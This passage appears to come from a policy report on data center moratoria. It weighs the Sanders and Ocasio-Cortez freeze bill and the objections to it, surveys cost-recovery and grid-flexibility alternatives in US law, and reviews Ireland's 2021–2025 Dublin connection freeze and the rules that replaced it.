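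In *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, AI Now warns that city and county pauses can push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections. It gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. A state pause would prevent moves within the state, and a national one would prevent moves anywhere in the country.

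AI Now wants the national freeze to be temporary. Local governments, states and utility regulators would use the time to write their own protections, and federal law would not override stricter local rules. More than 200 environmental groups have also asked for a national moratorium, and three Indigenous organizations and coalitions want a three-year pause on tribal lands.

AI Now cites the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill as a strong example, even though that bill has no time limit. If regulators made data centers pay their full costs and solved the water problems, AI Now's main reasons for a freeze would be gone, but the bill would keep construction frozen until Congress had also dealt with AI safety and jobs.

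### Would companies build dangerous AI anyway?

ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence but opposes a US ban on new data centers. Leahy and Alfour explain why in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. Their main objection is that AI companies build data centers only to get more capable systems. If companies can't build more data centers, they will spend the money on other ways of improving AI, such as better algorithms, and run the results in the data centers they already have.

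GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train originally. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73, almost 600 times less.

This example shows how little computing power a developer now needs to reproduce an old model. It is weaker evidence that developers could keep extending the frontier without more chips, because they were also buying far more chips over the same years. Supporters of a freeze add that researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. A company with a fixed number of chips would also have to take some away from paying customers to train a larger model. Guesses about the resulting delay range from months to several years.

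The bill also bans upgrades, but it is unclear whether the ban covers replacing old chips with new ones. If it covers only construction work, companies could keep making their existing sites more powerful by installing better chips. Ordinary local moratoria rarely try to stop companies from replacing their servers.

Companies could also build abroad. Leahy and Alfour mention the United Arab Emirates and China as possible destinations. In her Asterisk essay, Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1,000 to 3,300 MW in five years. She thinks nuclear treaties, which Sanders's language brings to mind, are a poor model because nuclear weapons need rare materials, while data centers mostly need land, power, cooling and fiber.

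The export ban partly addresses this objection, because land and power in the Gulf are of little use for frontier AI without advanced chips, many of which come from American companies. Purser agrees that the United States has significant leverage over the supply of high-end chips, but thinks long-lasting controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own. If so, the export ban would work best in its first years. Cities and counties have no power over exports, so the objection applies fully to local freezes.

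### Would a freeze help China?

Leahy and Alfour call a domestic data center ban "unilateral disarmament". They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because nobody could control such a system and it would threaten the government of the country that built it. But they treat computing power and today's AI systems differently because these also have military, scientific and economic uses. They argue that China would have no reason to follow if the United States gave up some of its computing power.

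Some people who want to slow AI but object to a construction freeze prefer an international agreement with inspections and penalties such as sanctions. It would take effect only after enough countries had joined, so no country would have to stop first and hope that others did the same.

Supporters of a freeze reply that American companies have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so the United States could stop building for a while without losing its lead. They also argue that a country that has stopped its own construction can more credibly ask other governments to do the same.

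The argument about America's lead supports a short freeze, but it gets weaker the longer the freeze lasts. The bill sets no time limit, and Congress could take many years to pass the laws needed to end the freeze. The bill's sponsors could reduce this problem by adding a date for Congress to review the freeze or by linking it to what other countries do.

### Is blocking buildings a substitute for governing AI?

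Some critics on the left want public control over AI but reject a construction freeze. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, compares moratoria to familiar local campaigns that tie up unwanted projects in red tape. It describes blocking data centers as a tempting shortcut and calls for democratic oversight of how AI develops. It also warns that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth.

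A freeze could benefit the largest companies by making computing power scarce. If nobody could build new data centers, companies that already owned them could charge more for computing power, and new competitors would have nowhere to put their chips. The bill requires AI companies to share their wealth with the public, but only under the laws that would end the freeze, so the requirement wouldn't apply while the freeze lasted.

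Purser asks what Congress would do with the extra time. She would prefer that it protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance and give a federal AI safety institute the power to test frontier models. She also thinks combining so many problems in one bill makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. For example, if both parties agreed on safety reviews for new models but not on union labor at construction sites, Congress could pass the safety law, but the conditions for ending the freeze would remain unmet.

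Whether that is a flaw depends on the goal. Somebody who mainly wants good rules would think the freeze had become an obstacle in an unrelated dispute over union labor, while somebody who thinks every year of delay makes catastrophe less likely would welcome a long dispute.

Sanders presents the freeze as a way to get public debate and democratic control, and the bill would give affected communities a veto over new data centers. The bill's supporters don't see the freeze as a replacement for oversight. They disagree with Jacobin and Purser mainly about how Congress would respond to the pressure, which nobody has tested.

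### Does a freeze tie AI safety to one side of politics?

Some people who fear superintelligence worry that the bill will damage their cause even if it never passes. They think many environmental complaints about data centers are weak, especially those about water, and that the public will see any construction ban as part of the environmental campaign against them. Opponents of regulation could then dismiss later proposals, such as limits on advanced chips, as left-wing environmentalism in disguise. For these critics, the best outcome is a bill that gets Congress talking about a pause and then fails.

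Purser similarly fears that a progressive-led moratorium could make AI safety a "left" issue when it needs support from both parties. She also argues that concerns about the environment and electricity costs drive the proposal, since Sanders raises them first and AI safety last. His office's February statement on Denver's moratorium, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, does begin with land, water and electricity. The bill fits her description less well, because its opening findings are nearly all about AI and only the one on Meta's Louisiana site mentions electricity.

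Opposition to data centers comes from both the left and the right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have allied against them. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* names Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, among the politicians who have supported moratoria in their own states. But support for a local pause doesn't necessarily extend to the federal bill, whose House cosponsors are all Democrats.

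Local opposition to data centers doesn't automatically turn into support for AI safety. Brookings says the most common worries in recent polls are environmental effects, costs and having large technology companies build nearby. Some supporters of an alliance think much of the opposition comes instead from anger about job losses and the power of technology companies. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Many people must therefore hold both worries, though the polls don't show whether one leads to the other.

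A reader who replied to Purser's essay defended the bill as a way to build a coalition. The reader argued that people worried about electricity costs or jobs might listen to a warning about AI if it came from someone who also took their concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, which unites groups that often dislike one another, including developers, free-market advocates, young renters and some socialists. Purser concedes that the bill might push Republicans to think harder about AI rules instead of going along with the Trump administration.

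Events since March don't show that the bill made AI safety too politically risky to support. By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were at odds with Trump because they wanted more government oversight of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They had their own reasons, so this is not evidence that the bill helped. The more lasting danger for safety advocates is that local opponents may leave the alliance once a developer agrees to pay for power lines and use less water.

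### A clause on untested models in a county ban

One AI safety supporter proposed asking a county commissioner who was already drafting a data center ban to add a clause barring AI companies from shipping untested models to the county. The clause was meant to raise the subject of AI models directly. The supporter didn't think moratoria were good policy, but would accept parts of one in return for some influence over it.

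The expected objection to the proposal was that such a rule is a matter for the state. The proposal was meant to make companies contest the clause and to get people to think about what an "untested model" is. A similar clause could go into a statewide ballot measure, which would introduce many voters to the idea even if it lost.

The clause would probably be legally weak. A county's zoning power covers the use of land within its borders, and a company can release a model over the internet without using any land there. A moratorium is also supposed to address planning concerns, and model testing is not one. An opponent could use the clause to attack the whole ban in court, so the drafters would at least need to say that the rest of the ban survives if a judge strikes the clause down.

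A narrower version might fit local powers better. A county could require a data center operator to disclose, as a condition of its permit, whether anyone will train frontier models at the site and who will test them. That would give the public information that even the federal bill's quarterly reports need not contain, though few counties could judge whether a company's tests were any good. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) already lists "Protect Constituents from AI Harms" among its local measures, alongside zoning, noise and water.

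### Rules aimed at chips, training runs or the AI itself

A government that wants to slow AI can also regulate it more directly. The table compares the main options.

| Rule | What it applies to | What officials would check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pause or size cap | Buildings of a certain type or size | Plans, permits and power use | Existing sites, and projects that move |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | AI data centers and their upgrades | Construction sites and company records | Better algorithms and foreign-made chips |
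| Chip controls | Sales or exports of advanced chips | Sales records and the chips' location | Chips already sold, and smuggling |
| Training threshold | Models trained with more than a set amount of computing | Records of training runs | Capable models that need less computing |
| Superintelligence ban | Systems with certain abilities | Tests of each system | Disputes over what a test proves |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, covers AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations), according to Congress Docket. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says a planned federal framework would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. The regulator would have to see what happened inside the data center, which a permit office does not need to do.

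A county that limits data centers to 25 MW, the usual limit in American local bans, could still allow a site that trains a model above the federal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip of the generation that Meta used for Llama 3 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A 25 MW site could power about 18,000 of these chips, which together would perform about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day and reach the threshold in a little over five months. Newer chips would take less time.

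The best argument for starting with buildings is that direct rules on AI training are harder to enforce. Permit offices and building inspectors already exist, whereas a regulator of training runs would need technical staff and access to company records. A developer might also split a training run between sites or reach the same capability with less computation. Rules on chips would be easier to enforce than rules on training but harder than rules on buildings, because officials can count chips but chips are much easier to move than a building.

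The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default and wants to delay it for as long as necessary. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast about whether chip tracking, training thresholds, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could provide more time. A building freeze might serve MIRI's goal, but people can share that goal without supporting a freeze.

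Sanders himself moved toward regulating AI directly in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times.

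This approach avoids many of the problems with regulating buildings. The new bill would apply to dangerous AI in old data centers as well as new ones, and would not restrict a video-streaming company. But its definition of superintelligence is very broad, including systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the proposal, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. The ban might apply to a product already on the market, and the new agency would have to decide whether it does before it could enforce anything.

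The objection about China also remains. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Under Leahy and Alfour's distinction, someone could support this bill's ban on superintelligence but oppose its pause on other advanced AI for the same reason they oppose a freeze on data centers.

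## The case against moratoria: build, and charge data centers their costs

People who oppose moratoria disagree about how serious the problems with data centers are. The Trump administration, developers and some unions stress that a pause would give up jobs, tax revenue and an advantage over China. Researchers at Brookings and many legislators accept that data centers can strain grids and raise bills, but think governments can deal with those problems while construction continues.

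### What a pause would give up

The administration's case relies heavily on competition with China. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. At the signing he said China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while the United States had built one, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. AI depends on data centers and the power to run them, so a country that is slow to build either could lose its lead. Some Democrats who want stricter cost rules partly agree. *The Power for the People Act*, a fact sheet from Rep. Paul Tonko's office on one such bill, calls data centers critical to national security and a source of well-paid work.

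For a county, the best argument against a moratorium is tax revenue. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion from data centers in fiscal 2027. That is about $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. Without that revenue, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services.

Few places can expect that much. Loudoun has 233 data centers, more than anywhere else in the world, so the revenue averages about $5.6 million per data center. That amount could still transform the budget of a small rural county.

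The money hasn't made data centers popular in Loudoun. Parker Slaybaugh, whose firm advises developers and conducts polls, said they are "pretty well despised" there, and a county supervisor proposed a moratorium in July. But Loudoun has the highest median household income of any American county, so its residents may need the revenue less than people elsewhere. Slaybaugh thinks residents want to see what the money buys, such as a new school or a lower property tax bill.

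The evidence on permanent jobs is weaker. Texas waives its 6.25 percent sales tax on equipment for data centers that invest at least $200 million over five years and create at least 20 qualifying jobs. At those minimums, a data center invests $10 million per job, and if the whole $200 million were spent on exempt equipment, the state would give up $12.5 million, or $625,000 per job. Many sites will employ more than 20 people. *Bipartisan permitting bill is a Trojan horse that harms marginalized Americans* (Conner and Dedmond, 2026) cites a warning from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, that data centers often come to low-income communities without promising any jobs after construction.

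Construction work is a more convincing benefit, and it is why some unions support the buildout. Workers can also take their skills to other projects. Amazon is investing $10 billion in two data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Thousands of people applied for a paid training course it ran nearby, and twenty trainees finished it in September 2025.

The cost of a moratorium depends on what the developer does next. If the project waits a year, the county loses a year of tax revenue and gets the jobs later. If the project moves to another county, the first county loses all of the revenue, but the United States keeps the computing power. The argument that moratoria help China is therefore weak against one county's pause. It matters more for a national freeze, or for local pauses so widespread that companies run out of suitable sites.

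### Conditions instead of a halt

Brookings thinks a moratorium can give a community time to gather information and negotiate a benefit agreement, in which a developer promises specific payments or services. But it argues that local pauses won't slow projects already under way or reduce demand for computing power. It wants public reporting on each site's effects, and binding rules, rather than companies' voluntary pledges, to protect ratepayers.

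E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* reports that Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who helped write BAAJA, shares AI Now's worry that local pauses push data centers to places with weaker protections. But Heinrich sees this as a reason to oppose moratoria.

The best argument for setting conditions on data centers is that a moratorium stops good and bad projects alike, while conditions stop only developers who won't meet them. A statewide rule on costs can also protect people a county pause can't, because it applies wherever in the state a data center is built.

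A town can also choose data center sites in advance. The mayor of Elk Grove Village, near Chicago, proposed setting aside several hundred acres with industrial zoning, utilities and no homes nearby. Lance Alvarez of NTT Global Data Centers said this works for smaller sites but is of limited use for campuses that need a gigawatt (1,000 MW), as Saxena reports.

### How a minimum payment protects other customers

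A large-user rate is a separate set of electricity prices and contract terms for customers above a certain size. It means the utility doesn't have to average the cost of serving data centers with the cost of serving everyone else. Oregon's regulator ordered the utility Portland General Electric to create one for data centers above 20 MW, according to Energy Storage Wire's *FERC Complaint Asks Federal Regulators to Reallocate PJM Transmission Costs*. Compute Law Blog reports that Virginia will start one in 2027.

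Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) distinguishes two costs that the rate can recover. Embedded cost is the customer's fair share of the cost of the existing grid. Incremental cost is the cost of new equipment that the utility wouldn't need without that customer, such as a substation built for one campus.

Suppose a utility builds a substation and power lines for a 200 MW campus. The cost, including interest, comes to $12 million a year for 15 years, and the utility has 300,000 other customers. The numbers are invented, but the contract works like this:

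1. Before construction, the campus reserves 200 MW for 15 years and provides collateral, such as a bank guarantee.
2. The rate is $75,000 a year per megawatt of peak demand. The campus must pay for at least 80 percent of what it reserved, or 160 MW, so its minimum payment is $12 million a year.
3. If the campus uses all 200 MW, it pays $15 million. The extra $3 million goes toward the existing grid.
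4. If it uses only 80 MW, it still pays $12 million. Without the minimum, it would pay $6 million, and covering the other $6 million would cost each of the other customers $20 a year.
5. If it closes after five years, it owes the remaining $120 million. The utility can use the collateral if the company doesn't pay. Without this protection, the other customers would each owe $40 a year for ten years.

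The protection depends on the terms. With a 60 percent minimum, the campus could pay as little as $9 million a year, leaving $3 million for other customers to cover. If the company goes bankrupt and its collateral is worth less than its remaining debt, those customers could owe the difference. A minimum payment also discourages developers from reserving power at five sites when they plan to build at one, which makes demand forecasts more reliable.

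Regional grid operators are proposing similar ideas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, told six of them in June 2026 to justify or change their rules for large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes their proposals. New England's operator wants cost recovery contracts with exit fees. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, would cap the amount its whole region pays toward an upgrade at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. If a 200 MW campus needed a $60 million upgrade, the region would share $25 million of the cost and the campus would pay the other $35 million.

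Utilities will still argue about which costs a data center caused. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays for Data Center* (2026) gives the example of a utility that has to replace a worn-out transformer anyway, but installs a larger one because a data center is coming. Only part of that cost is due to the data center. Costs are harder to assign on a regional grid. A critic quoted in Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs* said PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid operator, doesn't publish enough information to show how much cost data centers shift to others.

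Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* that new demand need not raise other customers' rates. This is plausible for the cost of wires and substations, but a large-user rate doesn't stop a data center from raising capacity prices for everyone. That is why Ohio's consumer advocate and other watchdogs also asked FERC to postpone PJM's December auction, as Monterose (2026) reports in *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*.

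### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

Utilities build their grids to meet demand in the busiest hours, so much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that can cut its demand during the busiest hours can use that capacity without making the utility build more.

Suppose a power line can carry 1,000 MW. Existing customers use up to 950 MW, but they exceed 800 MW for only 40 hours a year. If a new 200 MW data center campus needed full power at all times, peak demand would reach 1,150 MW and the utility would need another 150 MW of capacity. If the campus's operator agreed to cut back whenever the line was full, the campus could connect with no upgrade. If the cuts averaged 75 MW over those 40 hours, the campus would lose 3,000 megawatt-hours, less than 0.2 percent of its annual use.

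*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris and colleagues at Duke University, gives the best-known national estimate of how much new load the grid could take. It uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. It finds room for about 76,000 MW, equal to 380 campuses of 200 MW, if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum annual use. At 1 percent, the figure rises to about 126,000 MW.

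These figures are an upper limit on what the grid could accept. The estimate leaves out transmission limits, so a region could have spare generation but no way to deliver it to a particular campus. It also assumes that customers reliably cut their demand when asked. Data centers connected since 2024 have already used some of the spare capacity.

A data center can draw less power from the grid by pausing a training run or switching to batteries or generators. Pausing is harder for a site that handles users' requests, and diesel generators would add to air pollution, often on the hottest days.

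Grid operators are starting to offer earlier connections to customers who accept cuts to their electricity use. Under PJM's proposal, these customers would have to be able to reduce demand within five minutes. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a customer's first failure to do so and end it after the second.

Developers can't be sure the power cuts will stay rare. The Southwest Power Pool proposed a service that would cut off a customer's power whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour, which could happen for far more than a few dozen hours a year. Brattle's *FERC Rulemakings on Large Loads and Co-Location* (2026) warns that cuts could become more frequent as more customers sign up for flexible service. A developer who plans to keep expensive AI chips busy may prefer to wait for a full connection or build a power plant.

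### On-site power and water disclosure

A data center that generates its own power can draw less from the grid or avoid it entirely. Ireland now requires new data centers to provide generation or storage, and some American legislators want to make fully off-grid sites easier to build. Representative Nick Begich of Alaska presents his DATA Act as a way to win the AI race without making households subsidize it, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*.

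On-site generation can shift the burden to nearby residents and gas customers. Most developers who want power quickly choose gas, which pollutes the local air. *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) points out that households may also pay more for gas, or help pay for new pipelines. A campus that stays connected to the grid may still need it when its own plant breaks down. PJM therefore wants to cap the on-site generation a customer can subtract from its grid use at 50 MW, with some exemptions. A 200 MW campus with a 200 MW plant would count as 150 MW of grid demand.

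Congress has given less attention to water. If developers disclosed their peak use, a council could judge whether its pipes and treatment plant could handle it, but the town would still need an enforceable limit, like those in Yorkville and DeKalb, Illinois, to keep a developer to the amount it disclosed.

### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress passed one binding cost rule in 2026, but other proposals are still unfinished.

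| Measure | Status in early December | Data centers covered | Main rule on costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Passed by the House, not by the Senate | 100 MW or more at one site | States must consider making data centers pay for added infrastructure |
| BAAJA | Law since December 3 | All sizes, after a November rewrite | Utilities can't pass a data center's added retail costs to other customers |
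| Landsman's combined bill | Planned for the Congress that begins January 3 | Above 50 MW in his existing rate bill | FERC would approve the rates that many utilities charge data centers |

The Ratepayer Protection Act passed the House 417 to 3 in September. It won by so much partly because it asks so little of states. They would have to consider a standard that makes data centers pay their costs, but they wouldn't have to adopt it (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). A state could hold hearings, reject the standard and leave its rates unchanged.

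Tonko said Congress should go further. Food & Water Watch, which wants a national moratorium, said of the bill, "This is not it," according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who supported the bill, replied that it was an important first step and that Congress must do more, according to Capitol Releases. Supporters also argued that many states are already adopting separate rates for large users. Analysts cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) said the bill would "largely reinforce" that trend. Hearings can help a willing regulator by putting utilities' costs on the public record, but they do little where a regulator would rather attract data centers with low rates.

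BAAJA goes further by prohibiting the cost shift. Before building or upgrading equipment for a data center, a utility must get financial guarantees or other funding from it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The data center remains liable if it closes or stops buying power early. States can charge it more than the cost it adds and use the difference to lower other customers' bills.

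The September draft applied these protections only to data centers of at least 20 MW. The November rewrite extended them to all sizes, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy, Nearly Half Of Senate Democrats Join* (2026), which cites the Bipartisan Policy Center. Pearce (2026), in *Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay*, says the bill covers existing sites, while Legal 500 read the September draft's cost protections as applying only to new connections.

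FERC has 90 days from the signing, until early March 2027, to propose new rules on transmission prices, and then up to a year to finish them. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies, cited by Heinrich's office, that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. The increase averages $3.5 billion a year nationwide. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the cost of a single capacity auction to data centers, so even if they paid for transmission in full, much of the problem of rising bills would remain.

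Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, who voted against BAAJA, also expects bills to rise, according to FOX 5 DC's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*.

Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio wants to combine his data center proposals into one "mega" bill in the next Congress. It would cover electricity costs, water disclosure, environmental effects and the return of land after a data center closes, and would ban secrecy agreements between developers and public officials. His existing rate bill would give FERC sole authority to approve the relevant rates, with fines of up to $10 million a day, but it excludes cooperatives and publicly owned utilities. Landsman isn't a clear opponent of moratoria, because he also thinks data center construction should slow until lawmakers have settled what protections residents need.

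### If the remedies work, the data center gets built

Charging data centers their costs would do little to slow frontier AI, because a company willing to spend billions of dollars on a data center is unlikely to cancel it over the price of a substation. Amazon's two Mississippi data centers cost an average of $5 billion each. BAAJA might collect an extra $35 billion from the whole industry over ten years, which would pay for about seven data centers at that price.

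Some of the remedies could even speed up AI development. A campus that agrees to cut its electricity demand for a few hours a year may connect years earlier than one that waits for a new transmission line. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* says the speed of getting power is often the industry's biggest constraint. It says BAAJA eases that constraint by speeding up gas pipelines and relaxing wetland permits, and also limits judges' ability to halt projects on federal land.

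A campus that pays its full costs and uses little water at peak times would satisfy somebody worried about household bills, but not somebody who wants less computing power for frontier AI. The conditions do not limit the number of chips or what the company does with them.

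## Dublin: a four-year connection freeze and the rules that replaced it

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), adopted rules that in practice stopped new data centers from getting grid connections around Dublin. In December 2025 it replaced them with a policy that lets data centers connect if they bring their own power supply. Irish data centers nearly doubled their electricity use in the meantime, because companies already held contracts for much more power than they were using.

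### A large load on a small grid

Dublin is Europe's second-largest data center market, with about 1,150 MW operating in mid-2025, according to Mondaq's *Back Online*, a guide from the law firm William Fry. That is little more than one of the gigawatt campuses that AI companies now plan, but it is a lot for Ireland. Demand across the island, including Northern Ireland, ranged from a low of 3,095 MW in June 2024 to a peak of 7,502 MW in January 2025. EirGrid (2026), which runs Ireland's transmission grid, estimates in *MPID 345 Fault Ride Through, Rate of Change of Frequency* that data centers can make up about 11 percent of the peak and 26 percent of the minimum, roughly 800 MW in both cases. Their share rises when other customers use less, because data centers draw almost as much power at night as during the day.

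Most operators want to build in Dublin or neighboring Meath. Electricity supply there only just keeps up with existing homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups seek High Court review of fossil-fuel allowances for data centres* (2026). A wind farm on the west coast can't relieve a shortage in Dublin if the power lines into the city are at capacity.

### The criteria of November 2021

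The CRU issued its direction to the grid companies on November 23, 2021, after EirGrid advised it about network limits and security of supply, according to an answer in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). The companies had to prioritize data centers by location, on-site generation and ability to reduce demand when required (Oireachtas, 2022). A site in a constrained part of the grid, such as Dublin, therefore started at a disadvantage.

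None of these criteria was a ban, and the CRU held that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the grid companies could offer a connection only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* concludes that the criteria were strict enough to work as a moratorium anyway. Accounts differ on whether the freeze covered the whole country or only the Dublin region, probably because the criteria applied everywhere but were hardest to meet around Dublin.

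The CRU is independent of ministers and answers to a parliamentary committee. Unlike the zoning moratoria in American counties, its freeze did not need a vote by parliament or a local council.

### Electricity use nearly doubled during the freeze

The direction covered new connection offers, so companies could still use their existing contracts. Capacity's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland’s 23bn data centre market* put the country's data center capacity at about 900 MW in 2021, with another 255 MW under construction across eight projects.

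Existing contracts covered much more than that. EirGrid reports that it has contracted more than 2,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) to data centers and other new technology users. Irish connection contracts are measured in MVA, and one MVA is close to a megawatt. The total is more than twice what data centers currently draw, and it excludes contracts with ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution grid.

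A connection contract sets the maximum power a site can draw, and a company may take years to fill its building with servers. A site with a 100 MW contract that drew 40 MW in 2021 could draw 80 MW in 2025 without requesting more capacity.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office, the CSO, publishes the yearly totals.

| Year | Data center use (million megawatt-hours) | Growth on previous year | Share of metered electricity |
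|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.03 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.01 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.27 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.34 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 10% | 23% |

From 2021 to 2025, Ireland's data centers increased their annual electricity use by 3.65 million megawatt-hours, or 91 percent, up from an increase of 2.25 million in the four years before the freeze. All other customers together increased theirs by 0.83 million, or 3 percent, from 2021 to 2025. By 2025, data centers used more electricity than all of Ireland's urban households, which accounted for 18 percent of the total.

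Growth did slow, from 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in each of the last two years. The freeze may have contributed by keeping new sites off the grid, but the totals don't show how much of the slowdown came from the freeze rather than companies' own plans. The totals are also partly estimated because the CSO's source data doesn't classify data centers separately. The CSO identifies them through company names, industry reports and checks on large customers. EirGrid gives a higher share for 2024, about 24 percent, but its figure includes other new technology loads.

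More growth is coming from sites that the freeze didn't affect. The Irish Times reported in March 2026 that data centers' share would reach 30 percent in the coming years even if no new ones got permission. EirGrid's middle forecast is 30 percent by 2032.

### The policy of December 2025

The CRU published a draft of its new policy in February 2025 and the final version on December 12. Its announcement described data centers as core infrastructure for an innovative economy, so the CRU was not trying to keep them out permanently. The policy replaces the 2021 direction and covers all new data center applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, describe it as a new bargain in which large data centers can connect to the grid only if they provide generating capacity and new renewable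 power.

The rules depend on the maximum power a site can take from the grid. The policy doesn't cover sites below 1 MVA, although the grid companies still consider their location. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA must provide generation or storage, which can be behind their own meter and reduce what they take from the grid. The strictest rules start at 10 MVA and cover nearly every hyperscale data center in Ireland, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use.

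For a 200 MW campus, the process described in *Back Online* would work roughly like this:

1. The developer finds a location where the existing grid can supply 200 MW without major new infrastructure. Otherwise, the grid operator rejects the application.
2. It applies for planning permission for the data center before a mandatory meeting with EirGrid, and only then applies for a connection.
3. EirGrid tests whether the campus would stay connected, or reconnect quickly enough, after a brief disturbance on the grid.
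4. The developer gets full planning permission for enough generation or storage to cover the campus's entire demand. The period for challenging that permission in court must end before the developer can accept a connection offer.
5. It builds the generation on site or nearby, with a separate grid connection and meter. The campus can't increase the power it draws until the matching generation is running.
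6. Within six years of starting up, the campus gets at least 80 percent of its annual electricity from new Irish renewable projects. If it misses the target, the grid operator can reduce its permitted demand or end its contract.

Meeting the renewable requirement alone would be a large project. Running at full load all year, the campus would need about 1.4 million megawatt-hours from new renewables. If wind farms average 30 percent of their maximum output, that would take about 530 MW of turbines. Existing wind farms and those with state subsidies don't count, but older ones that a developer has rebuilt do.

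The generation requirement addresses rising capacity prices, a problem that American large-user rates don't solve. Under the Irish policy, new demand comes with a matching amount of new supply. The generators must also take part in the wholesale electricity market, so other customers can use their power when the data center doesn't need it.

The location rule could in effect prolong Dublin's connection freeze. In its guide, William Fry expects grid capacity there to stay extremely tight in the short to medium term, and considers sites elsewhere, especially near renewable generation, much stronger candidates. According to Mondaq, the government is also planning "green energy parks", mostly for after 2030, where large electricity users could locate near renewable power.

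### When data centers leave the grid together

The new policy applies to new data center connections. Data centers that are already connected have created another problem, which gets worse as they use more power.

When a short circuit hits a transmission line, the voltage dips across a wide area until automatic switches isolate the fault. Most Irish data centers switch almost instantly to backup power to protect their computers, even if the fault is far away, and then stay off the grid for an extended period. Power plants recover much faster, so the grid has more power than its customers are using.

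The surplus raises the grid's frequency above its normal 50 cycles a second. If the frequency rises too far or too fast, protection systems can disconnect generators across the grid, so a brief local fault can threaten the whole island's supply. EirGrid has recorded how much demand was lost in four faults so far.

| Date | Location of the fault | Data center demand lost | Share of all data center demand |
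|---|---|---|---|
| January 7, 2022 | Limerick | 74 MW | 16% |
| December 13, 2022 | Dublin | 204 MW | 34% |
| January 26, 2025 | Dublin | 321 MW | 44% |
| May 8, 2025 | Dublin | 387 MW | 52% |

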